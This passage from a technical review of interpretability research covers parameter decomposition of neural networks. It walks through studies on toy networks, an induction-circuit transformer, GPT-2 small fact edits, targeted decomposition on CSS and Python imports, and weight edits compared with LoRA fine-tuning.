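The squared error favours ignoring half the functions, whereas the fourth power favours computing all of them roughly. According to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), the trained network assigns each input a sparse pattern of neurons and recovers the outputs with a linear map. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned patterns with hand-designed ones, the loss was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high. This substitution tests a complete explanation, so the answer that decomposition methods should recover from this network is much better supported. Counting neurons would not have been enough, because several mechanisms are consistent with a layer much narrower than its number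 of features, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes.

### A transformer that copies a token

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the stochastic method to a small transformer that has to form an induction circuit, a well-studied two-step copying mechanism. The transformer reads a sequence in which a special token s appears twice, at a random position and at the end, and has to predict the token that followed the first s. For example, the answer for "k s m p r s" is m.

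The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers, so it needs both layers. In the first, m attends to the s before it and stores the fact that it follows s. In the second, the final s attends to m based on this stored fact and copies m's identity.

The decomposition recovered this circuit. It used one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, one in the first value matrix and 11 in the second value matrix. Almost all of them were important only at the expected positions. Christensen and Smith think the second value matrix needs more because it must carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. They also found that the first key subcomponent lines up each token with the position after it. As expected, leaving out the positional information when computing the query at m cut m's attention to s from 1.0 to 0.09.

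With the causal importances as masks, the reconstruction loss was very low, about 0.0001, whether all the matrices were replaced together or one at a time. But training also used these masks, which makes the test easier, and no worst-case search is reported. The KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. The larger figure could be harmless, because only the prediction at the final token counts and most of the first layer's attention doesn't affect it. A separate figure for the attention at m would show whether the part that affects this prediction is accurate.

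### Two sentences in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, a decomposition can write the two answers directly from a few new subcomponents in the last layer and mark everything else as unimportant. To prevent this, they replaced the original weights in only a random subset of layers at each step, an approach similar to the one Bushnaq and colleagues later used on the 67-million-parameter model. A shortcut in one layer then fails whenever that layer keeps its original weights, and it may not work with the original weights in other layers.

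The result had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were important only on "obe" and "Bryant" and one only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original model with

W ← W − (ûᵀWv̂) ûv̂ᵀ

where v̂ and û are the directions that the subcomponent reads and writes, scaled to length 1. This removes everything the matrix carries from v̂ to û, including anything beyond the subcomponent's own share. It therefore tests the directions but not the subcomponent's strength.

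The edits greatly reduced the probability of the right sport and had little effect on 100 other facts. For basketball, the largest drop required removing a direction on both the first and last name. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected only the step from athlete to sport.

The editing results are promising, but they leave the quality of the decomposition uncertain. Christensen and Smith call their evaluation qualitative, and they don't give fidelity scores for GPT-2 like those for the copying network. They also show that a successful edit doesn't necessarily reveal where a model stores a fact. On the basketball prompt, they could zero the whole MLP layer where editing worked best without destroying the answer. They conclude that the fact isn't stored there, although the answer could also survive if the model had a second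 copy of the fact elsewhere.

### Decomposing only what a task needs

A decomposition trained on a few inputs can reproduce the correct outputs for them perfectly and still be useless for editing. Take the two-by-two matrix W from the first section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and suppose the only input tested is (2, 0). Subcomponent A, which reads (1, 0) and writes (3, 1), gives the correct output of (6, 2). So does a subcomponent that reads (1, 4) and writes (3, 1), because the input's second entry is zero. Subtracting A from W leaves the output for (0, 1) at (1, 3), but subtracting the other subcomponent changes it to (−11, −1).

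Targeted parameter decomposition, the method of Vigouroux and Sharkey, avoids this by training on two streams of text. The target text contains the behaviour to explain, and the other stream is a sample of the model's general training data. The remainder of each matrix becomes a catch-all for mechanisms that the target text doesn't use:

- On target text, a worst-case search can weaken the remainder and the unimportant subcomponents, so the important subcomponents have to reproduce the output themselves.
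- On general text, the remainder stays at full strength while random masks weaken the unimportant subcomponents.
- The penalty on causal importance applies to both streams but not to the remainder.

In the example, weakening the subcomponent that reads (1, 4) would spoil the output for (0, 1), so that subcomponent would need a high importance for that input and incur a penalty, whereas A would not. On the compressed-computation network, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three of the 100 functions and recovered exactly three mechanisms in the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for the full decomposition.

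They then decomposed the 67-million-parameter model on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the full decomposition's compute and gave 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. A submodel of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English it mostly predicted "the". The submodel is therefore specific to CSS, though even there it typically gives the expected tokens only about 0.55 times the probability that the original model does.

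Many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also important outside CSS, so deleting them all would damage other abilities. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead looked for subcomponents that are often important on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One of these is important on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time worsened the model's predictions on CSS but did not change its predictions on other languages.

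### Removing and swapping memorised completions

The most demanding edits in their work involve two phrases very common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The target model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embedding. Its targeted decomposition had 248 subcomponents, some of which were important for only one of the two phrases.

Removing the subcomponents specific to one phrase completely suppressed its completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried an ordinary decomposition trained only on the two prompts. It too reproduced both completions correctly, but removing any of its subcomponents had large side effects elsewhere.

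They then tried to make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Suppose that one subcomponent, u₁v₁ᵀ, is specific to numpy and another, u₂v₂ᵀ, is specific to pandas. On their own prompts they read amounts a₁ and a₂. The edit keeps what each one reads and exchanges what they write:

u₁v₁ᵀ becomes (a₂/a₁) u₂v₁ᵀ, and u₂v₂ᵀ becomes (a₁/a₂) u₁v₂ᵀ

The edited subcomponent reads a₁ on the numpy prompt and writes a₂u₂, which is what the pandas subcomponent wrote on the pandas prompt before the edit. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped two pairs in the tenth layer, one in the value matrix and one in the second MLP matrix. The model then gave the exchanged completions, including inside ordinary code. The KL divergence was below 0.1 on most other tokens, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

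This is stronger evidence than the removal because training never rewards exchangeable write directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey also chose the pairs in advance and tried no others, so they didn't pick a success from many failures. But short memorised phrases are an easy target, as they acknowledge, and most knowledge in a language model is unlikely to be tied to so few tokens.

They also looked for hidden duplicates like the two copies at the start of this section. If a subcomponent has a duplicate in the remainder, removing the subcomponent should do little harm in the full model but much more in a submodel without the remainder. They first tried this test on a toy transformer trained to copy a number. During training they randomly switched off one or the other of its attention layers, which forced each layer to learn the task. The decomposition missed many of the duplicates. The test later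 found no sign of missing parts for numpy and pandas but some for CSS. It works only for a small share of subcomponents, so it can't rule out duplicates in either case.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues edited the 67-million-parameter model to make it complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that ":" would be followed by "o". A simple rule for the token ":" wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses. They found six subcomponents in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that are important on the first character of emoticons and almost nowhere else. In one of these, they kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with the one that raises the probability of "o".

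They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each place where the subcomponent is important and on every token in the dataset where it isn't. They compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable matrix to the existing weights. The LoRA training rewarded "o" at the right places and penalised changes to the surrounding tokens.

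| LoRA training examples | Side effects on nearby tokens | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better than the edit | Edit better than LoRA |
| 947 | LoRA better than the edit | LoRA better than the edit |

The edit did what Bushnaq and colleagues predicted, but ordinary fine-tuning did it with fewer side effects once it had enough examples. They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They suspect that some of the side effects come from the layer between the edit and the output, and that a better write direction would reduce them.

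The comparison mainly measures how useful the decomposition is for editing. LoRA can change behaviour without a correct account of the model's mechanisms, so a successful edit is not by itself evidence that the decomposition gives one. The decomposition helped LoRA too, because the LoRA examples came from places where the edited subcomponent is important. The success rate was measured in those places as well, so it won't show whether the subcomponent misses some emoticons. An independently collected list of emoticons would be a better test.

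### Fine-tuning a single number

A later exploratory hackathon project at Goodfire used the same decomposition to remove the model's ability to predict German. It trained only the strengths of existing subcomponents, without limiting them to the range from 0 to 1, and added no new weights. The first attempt adjusted 16 subcomponents, most of which had labels about foreign languages in general. It also damaged the model's predictions of French, Spanish and Italian.

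Only one subcomponent had a label that mentioned German alone, so the next attempt trained a single number, the strength of that subcomponent. The best solution reversed its sign. With about four tokens of German training text, the loss on German rose to the level of random guessing, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do the same. With more German text, LoRA also badly damaged the model's French and Spanish, which training the single number left almost unchanged. The training penalised changes only on English, not on French or Spanish.

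The edit relied on more data than the four tokens, because the decomposition and its labels had already drawn on much more German text. The edit also unexpectedly damaged the model's Italian, and a closer look at the subcomponent suggested that its German label was too narrow. The project didn't compare the edit with one based on sparse autoencoders, so it can't show that decomposing the weights was necessary.

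### What a failed edit shows

If an edit doesn't produce the intended change, the subcomponent may still do what the researcher thinks it does. Other subcomponents may do the same job, as the six emoticon subcomponents might, or a later layer may counteract the change. The failure still shows that the explanation is too incomplete to predict the edit's effect. Comparing several edits can narrow down the cause. For basketball, removing the directions on both names worked better than removing either alone, which suggests that each name carries the information.

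What an unwanted side effect shows depends on the edit. If removing or weakening a subcomponent changes the predictions where its causal importance is 0, the result directly contradicts the decomposition. Changing what the subcomponent writes can have side effects without contradicting the decomposition, because its importance may be 0 only where later layers don't use its original output. If it is edited to write the direction for "o" instead, "o" becomes more likely in places where the original subcomponent had no effect. Side effects from reversing a subcomponent's sign don't contradict the decomposition either, since an importance of 0 only implies that the subcomponent can be removed or weakened without changing the predictions.

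A tester can tell these cases apart by first removing the subcomponent without rewriting it. If removal alone causes the side effects, the causal importances are wrong for those inputs. If the side effects appear only after the rewrite, the decomposition may be right, and the editor needs a subcomponent that responds to almost nothing outside the intended context.
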